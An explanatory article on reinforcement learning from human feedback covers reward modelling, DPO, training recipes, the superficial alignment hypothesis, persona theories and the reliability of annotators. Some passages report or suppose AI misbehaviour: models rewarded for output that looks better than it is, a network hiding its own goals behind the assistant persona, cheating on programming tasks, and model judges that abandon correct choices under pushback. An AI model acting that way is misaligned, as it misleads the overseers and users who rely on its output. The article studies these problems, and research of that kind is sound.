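# Limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback for aligning language models

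## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between alternatives. Its main use today is to turn a large language model, a neural network that generates text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. People read several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict those choices and scores any answer, and further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the people who make the comparisons, still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. Most criticism of the method concerns one particular step.

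### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, which uses text but no human judgements. A network processes a very large collection of documents and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model is trained only to continue documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, but it may also produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

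Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Training on more text does not remove this difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should contain knowledge of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. A coding assistant should similarly recognise common programming mistakes but write code as well as the rare good programmer. The base model has learned both the mistakes and the skill, so a further step is needed to select between them.

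That selection happens during post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining and includes RLHF. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the field grew around RLHF and then widened into a larger set of techniques.

The classic method, made famous by OpenAI's InstructGPT, has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, annotators (people paid to write or judge answers) write examples of good responses, and developers train the base model to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in this stage. In the second stage, which used 33,000 prompts, annotators compare the model's answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The third stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, since the reward model supplied the scores. Developers can repeat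 the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's answers.

Annotators compare outputs instead of only writing more examples because people can recognise success at some tasks that they cannot demonstrate or define in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on such tasks, and their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They showed a person two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, which took less than an hour. The team also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores.

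*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model 86% of the time. Summarization needed 60,000 comparisons, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because some annotators treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

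### Turning choices into a score

A comparison says which of two answers someone preferred and nothing about by how much. To get a number out of many such choices, most systems assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

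The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer exchanged for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y_w is the answer that the annotator chose and y_l the one passed over, the loss for that pair is

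−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Training reduces this loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. InstructGPT's annotators ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. It also treats all disagreement as noise around one underlying score. Under the formula, the chance that a person picks the lower-scored option shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but people keep making slips at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore built in a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

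### Optimising against the score

Once the reward model is ready, the language model is trained as a policy, π, the reinforcement learning term for what is here a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. In each training step, the policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes these adjustments in small, bounded steps.

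Chasing the score alone goes wrong quickly. Ziegler and colleagues note that an unconstrained policy would drift into incoherent text, because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and its scores mean little far away from them. (The stage at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls is over-optimisation.) The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The full objective is to maximise

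E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, the average over those answers of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong optimisation of the score.

This problem has an exact solution:

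π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy, in other words, takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose a model can give only three answers to some prompt, with the probabilities and scores below.

| | Reference probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 | Best of 16 |
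|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 0 | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Answer B | 30% | 1 | 29% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Answer C | 20% | 2 | 53% | 97% | 97% |
| Average score | 0.70 | | 1.35 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| KL divergence | 0 | | 0.32 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰, e¹ and e², or about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives weights of 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each weight by their sum of 2.79 gives the percentages. Answer C was the least likely and is now the most likely, but the other two still have substantial probability. At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large and answer C gets nearly all the probability. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its score, because the formula multiplies the reference probability.

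Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and adjustment. Two other methods reach roughly the same result with less computation.

Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws N answers, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, 16 draws miss answer C with probability 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, so the result is almost the same as with β = 0.25. Researchers had long used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence, which measures how far this method moves from the reference model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and can be well above the true value. In the example, it gives 1.84, while the actual divergence is 1.47. They also showed that the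 selected answer beats an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for 16 draws. The method requires extra computation whenever the model is used, since every reply takes N attempts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the invention of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the exact solution and turns it round. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

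The awkward Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

−log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, as in supervised learning, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and optimises the same penalised objective as RLHF, so doubts about either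 also apply to DPO.

### What the method achieved

InstructGPT was a set of models built on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest base model at the time. Annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators chose InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented content was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

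Some of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning, but when Ouyang and colleagues tested the stages separately, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat those trained only on demonstrations. The annotators who judged the results had also supplied the training data, but a second group, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias, and scores on several public language benchmarks dropped during reinforcement learning until the team mixed some pretraining text back in.

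### The recipe today

Few developers publish their full training recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of open models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.27 million examples, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version took roughly 9 days, compared with 47 days for everything before it.

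Olmo 3's training follows an outline similar to InstructGPT's but uses almost no human comparisons. Other models wrote most of the fine-tuning answers. To make a preference pair, the team gave the same prompt to two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and labelled the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, without checking which was better. The team trained a second model, Olmo 3 Instruct, on 259,922 pairs, some labelled by the same rule and others by a GPT model. Human preferences still influence training through the real user requests among the prompts, the staff's informal trials of candidate models, and, indirectly, whatever human feedback shaped the models that wrote and judged the answers.

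An early version of Olmo 3 had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Continued supervised fine-tuning on a large model's answers alone lowered the score to 64.5, while preference training on the same answers paired with a small model's poor ones raised it to 72.9. The model improved by learning from the contrast between the answers. Preference training was originally meant to capture what people want, but this recipe uses it largely to improve reasoning and coding.

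The reinforcement learning stage has changed too. For about four-fifths of the prompts the reward is verifiable: a program checks the answer against a known solution, a set of software tests or the constraints in the request. A language model scores the remaining fifth, which are general conversation. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, which is now common practice, and report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Taken literally, the formula with β at zero would put all probability on the top-scoring answer. Such a policy stays near its starting point because the size of each update is bounded and training is stopped at a chosen point.

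*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the same shift across the field. By 2024, open recipes had replaced the single pipeline of 2022 with fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards, while closed recipes used many rounds of RLHF. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

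It is harder to establish how far the leading laboratories still rely on people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the types of text in the training corpus, but the entry does not separate human comparisons from machine-made ones. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on crowd workers. According to the page *Anthropic* in an outside guide to that card, the company works with data-labelling platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. So at least one leading developer was still paying people to choose between answers in 2026, but these sources do not show what share of the training signal those choices make up.

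There are reasons to expect people to remain involved in the process. According to a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers turned to AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons, mainly because human annotation is expensive. The survey adds that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor, because a biased or overconfident AI judge distorts the objective. Lambert argues more generally that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a model's answers, so preference data stands in for one.

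### A map of the problems

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote the standard catalogue of what can go wrong with RLHF, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sort the problems by the step at which they arise: obtaining human feedback, fitting the reward model, or optimising the policy. Another group arises from training the reward model and policy together. Within each step, they call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could reasonably deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

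Careless mistakes by annotators who are tired or paid by the item are a tractable problem, because a developer can change how it pays them and check more of their work. A more fundamental problem is that people cannot reliably judge work on tasks that are too hard for them. People can also be misled, which is fundamental too, because training on human approval rewards a model for output that looks better than it is. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. The distinction also does not determine how serious a problem is, because better practice can greatly reduce a fundamental problem without removing it, and a tractable one can do damage for years if nobody pays to fix it.

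This account of the problems dates from a time when people made most of the comparisons. A training recipe like Olmo 3's avoids the problem of annotator fatigue, and for mathematics and code it replaces the learned reward with a check of the answer. When a model does the judging, the feedback reflects that model's faults, and training still optimises against an imperfect score.

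## How much preference training changes the base model

People who describe RLHF as a thin final layer on a language model usually mean that preference training comes last and adds little information to what the network learned in pretraining. Often they also mean that the base model's dispositions survive beneath the polite assistant. Some of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a short final step could still change behaviour deeply.

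The claim about order fits InstructGPT, whose training ended with reinforcement learning against a reward model, but not Olmo 3, whose developers used DPO in the middle and finished with reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. Pretraining has also changed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that pretraining data now includes text about earlier chatbots, which appears to influence the characters that newer models produce. Recent base models have therefore been trained on a good deal of text about AI assistants before post-training begins. The method in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) deliberately writes the wanted character into pretraining documents, then uses post-training to attach the assistant to that character.

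### Assistants from a thousand examples, or from a prompt

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", or roughly which of the styles of text it has learned suits a conversation. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn the model into an assistant.

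To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the rest from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. The training used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts, including GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

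The LIMA experiment shows how far a developer can get without preference training, but not how much preference training changes a model. LIMA was also weak at handling harmful requests, an area where developers rely heavily on preference training. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with such requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

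Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used base models as assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three worked examples before the user's question and lets the base model continue the text. On a set of 1,000 instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or surpassed the versions their developers had tuned as assistants.

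The same team measured the effect of tuning token by token. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, write an answer, then gave the base model the text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of base and tuned models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were connecting words such as "However", or words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer.

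These percentages understate the change because, at every position, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written. After the words "I cannot help with", a refusal is the most likely continuation for either model. In a 200-token answer, 6% is 12 tokens, and a single one near the beginning can determine whether the user gets help.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports a test of URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4. In the second turn of a conversation, the prompted base models did significantly worse than tuned ones, possibly because the prompt contained no examples of longer conversations. The quality of the base Mistral model's answers also depended on the decoding settings, which control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. With good settings, the base model could follow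 instructions without the URIAL prompt. The quality of the tuned model's answers hardly changed across settings, so one benefit of tuning is reliability.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Researchers have supported the superficial alignment hypothesis by adapting models with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a prompt alone. A thousand examples, 1% of the parameters and a page of instructions have no obvious common unit. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of a computer program as that unit.

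In their definition, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the level:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a pretrained model's parameters, θ, without counting them towards its length, the quantity becomes C(T_δ | θ). The hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is high and C(T_δ | θ) is low. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model must handle English, plan the steps and calculate, whereas one that can use a language model mainly has to draw on abilities the model already has.

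Each kind of evidence corresponds to a kind of program. One kind contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. Another contains the parameters of an adapter, a small set of additional weights. A third contains a compressed prompt. A program's length is the size of its script plus the data it carries, excluding standard software libraries. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many of these programs for SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and recorded the best score at each length. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

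On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. By comparison, pretraining used terabytes of text.

The team also compared the same networks at different stages of training. For Olmo 3 7B, the best GSM8K score any program achieved was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching the higher score took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After the same stage, SmolLM3's score levelled off only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) scored almost no better than programs of that length, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training thus greatly shortens the programs needed for the good performance that pretraining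 makes possible.

Part of this effect may simply come from the post-training data, which for both models included the tests' training sets. The program lengths are also upper limits, since nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but the existence of a shorter one would only strengthen the hypothesis.

A larger limitation is that length is almost no guide to how far an adapted model's behaviour has moved. For example, an instruction to refuse every request fits into a few bytes and changes every answer the model gives. The result is good evidence only that adapting a pretrained model takes little information.

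### Skills that need more than style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that the evidence for the hypothesis relied too heavily on chat. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy followed a power law, rising in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors continued to fall as the number of examples increased.

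They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. On the multi-step questions, the judge did favour the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. Preference judgements like those in the LIMA study can therefore reflect style and miss a large difference in ability, at least when the judge does not check the work.

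Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that any version of the hypothesis must specify a level of performance. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a short program, but much longer programs barely improved on that, so further gains may require far more information. The two sets of results would then be compatible, because a model can reach a good score with little data but may need much more to reach its best possible score.

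Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial effects of alignment from the deeper ones. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal representation of the text by a matrix to score each possible next token. The team took base Llama 2 models and trained only a correction to this matrix, leaving every earlier layer unchanged, so that the output imitated Llama-2-chat. They counted whatever the correction could reproduce as superficial, because they reasoned that it can change the choice of words but not how the network relates one part of the text to another.

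| Version of Llama 2 13B | Mathematics (higher is better) | Truthfulness (higher is better) | Unsafe answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Base model with corrected last layer | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-chat | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the correction reproduced all of the improvement in safety, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. In one example of the shortfall in mathematics, the corrected model set out the steps for totaling a bakery bill as neatly as Llama-2-chat did, but added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples left the model slightly less safe than before, probably because a model that learns to follow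 instructions also follows harmful ones.

The percentages depend on Chen and colleagues' choice to limit "superficial" to what a last layer can express. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for that limit, and they found that training only the last layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The safety result is harder to dismiss, because changing only the end of the network was enough to reproduce the refusals on this test. Light further fine-tuning can also weaken trained refusals.

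### Supervised examples or preferences

Most of these experiments concern supervised fine-tuning, or post-training as a whole. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the stages of post-training separately. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

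Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early in training, and sometimes by a lot. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

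Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets changed little, although their figures include some sizeable shifts. On climate change, for example, PPO raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points. They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually differed in tone or length but seldom in position.

To test this explanation, researchers generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured and moved it part of the way towards one it did not. PPO hardly moved the model because the KL penalty held it near its starting point, but a smaller penalty coefficient, β, allowed larger shifts. Preference training can therefore change the values a model expresses, but standard preference data does little to produce such a change.

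The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. In 2026 they took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared the results with the released models. The fine-tuned and released models behaved much alike in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful requests and in cheating on programming tasks. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it holds for other model families or later versions of Gemini. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that removing undesirable examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so the source of a trait may not be visible in the examples.

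Despite both results, human preferences may still have had considerable influence on these behaviours. Supervised examples often come from models that have already been through preference training, such as GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat. A new model can pick up the effects of an older model's preference training by copying its answers. In an experiment that compares the new model's training stages, those effects will appear to come from supervised fine-tuning.

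### The mask and the character

The idea that the base model survives beneath RLHF is best known from a cartoon. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces the idea to *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, which described a base model as a simulator that produces many characters but is not itself any of them. That December, a month after the launch of ChatGPT, an internet user called TetraspaceWest drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft. A second drawing showed GPT-3 after RLHF as the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. In a popular version from February 2023, the monster stands for pretraining, a human face for supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley, labeled "cherry on top", for RLHF.

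Others soon questioned whether there was a real identity behind the mask. A March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong suggested that there might be only more masks beneath it. The writer Gwern objected that masks do not compute anything, so something beneath them must produce the behavior.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turn the cartoon into a range of views that lead to different predictions. In the strongest version, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only to achieve them. Knowing the assistant's character would then not be enough to predict the system's behavior, because the network might stop playing the assistant in an unfamiliar situation. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.

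An intermediate possibility is that the model learns a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to change character whenever a user's interest flagged. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no single character did.

According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Its proponents are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left the assistant character badly underspecified. The original pretraining data contained no such AI to imitate, so the network had to fill in most of the personality itself.

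Several experiments support the view that post-training works with characters the base model already has. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the networks' internal activity. The main dimension of difference ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant close to the reviewer and consultant end. The base version of Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same dimensions. However, the base model was reading answers that the tuned model had written, so this shows that it can represent the difference between the characters, not that it would play them the same way.

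Lu and colleagues also found that the tuned models drift away from the assistant end in some conversations, especially when users are emotionally vulnerable or press the models about their own nature. Harmful or bizarre replies become more likely as the models drift. The team concludes that post-training steers a model towards one region of character space but "only loosely tethers" it there. Keeping internal activity within its normal range along this dimension reduced such replies without reducing the models' capabilities.

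*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows directions for character traits in the activations of Olmo 3 7B through its training. These directions formed early in pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behaviour. Post-training mainly altered how strongly the traits appeared. Most of the suppression happened during DPO, the preference-training stage, which weakened existing traits without erasing them.

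*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could still pass to the assistant. This behavioural result would be hard to explain if the network represented the assistant separately from the people described in its training data. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses the persona account to study how much of a finished model's behaviour researchers can work out from its base model.

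Other findings suggest that post-training also changes the model beneath the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue an unfinished user message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that would cause mass harm. The model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, while the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Post-training had thus changed the model's predictions even in the user's text, where a change limited to the assistant persona should not appear.

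Marks and colleagues note that the result could mean the network has acquired preferences of its own, or that the assistant's traits carry over into the network's other writing, among other possible explanations. In most text outside a conversation, post-trained models still behave much like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a poem request without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file.

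Evidence on whether post-training can create new abilities is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite work by Guo and others in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and by Donoway and others in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Minder and others found that under 1% of the internal features they examined were specific to the post-trained model, and many of those related to refusals and other assistant behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect the case that post-training only selects among abilities the base model already has to weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

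### Changes in how well models predict people

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training preserves what a base model has learned about human behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. A model reads a transcript up to a participant's choice and is scored on the probability it gives to what the participant actually chose, even when that choice was a mistake.

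Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average difference was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These figures are in Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical spread of the data, and by the usual convention even 0.2 counts as small. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

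Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues rule this out as the only cause of the result. If the models still favoured the most common human choice, only too strongly, they should have picked the right choice as often as the base models did, and they did not. Adding a participant's age, education and other details to the prompt made almost no difference to either kind of model.

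The largest losses were in language experiments and reasoning problems. People rely on rules of thumb when they reason, and training that rewards correct answers may overwrite what the base model learned about those habits. The study does not isolate preference training from the rest of post-training, so the loss cannot be attributed specifically to RLHF. Further training does not always cause such a loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of human responses, predicted people's responses better after fine-tuning than before, by an average of 0.28, on experiments that were not in its training data.

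## How reliable the human judgements are

RLHF assumes that a person who compares two answers prefers one of them, reports that preference correctly and would make the same choice again. When an answer can be right or wrong, RLHF also assumes that the person can tell which it is. Random slips, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for, are the easiest errors to deal with because they cancel out over many comparisons. Errors that many annotators share remain, and a model can learn to give answers that cause them.

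### Choices that people do not recognise

People often fail to notice when a choice they made is switched for another, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

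Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the test to the kind of work RLHF annotators do. Fifty paid participants recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They had to explain ten of their choices in writing, but for four of those, the page that asked for reasons showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

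One pair of answers was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw a different answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

In 21% of the swaps, people defended the substituted answer with details from it. In 34.5%, they described the answer they had originally chosen, so they still remembered some of it, but they did not object to the substitute. Another 35.5% of the written reasons were too vague to match either answer.

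These results do not show that the recorded preferences were wrong. Participants made their choices before the swap, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation. Testing whether preferences are stable would require showing the same people the same pairs twice, which Wu leaves to future work. The study also has one author and a small sample, and language models did most of the sorting of people's reasons.

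Participants in the experiment agreed with the existing labels in the HH-RLHF training data only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's annotators about 63% of the time. Many of these pairs are probably close calls, but a reward model still has to learn from them.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. After a model chose an answer and explained why, the next message said in a neutral tone that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time. However, the models could still reread their explanations. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

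In a separate condition, Wu attributed the right choice to the models but told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model then switched answers in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error invalidated the condition for two others. Automatic labelling does not normally involve arguing with the judge, so the result matters most where a judge sees someone's opinion before deciding.

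### What wrong labels do to a reward model

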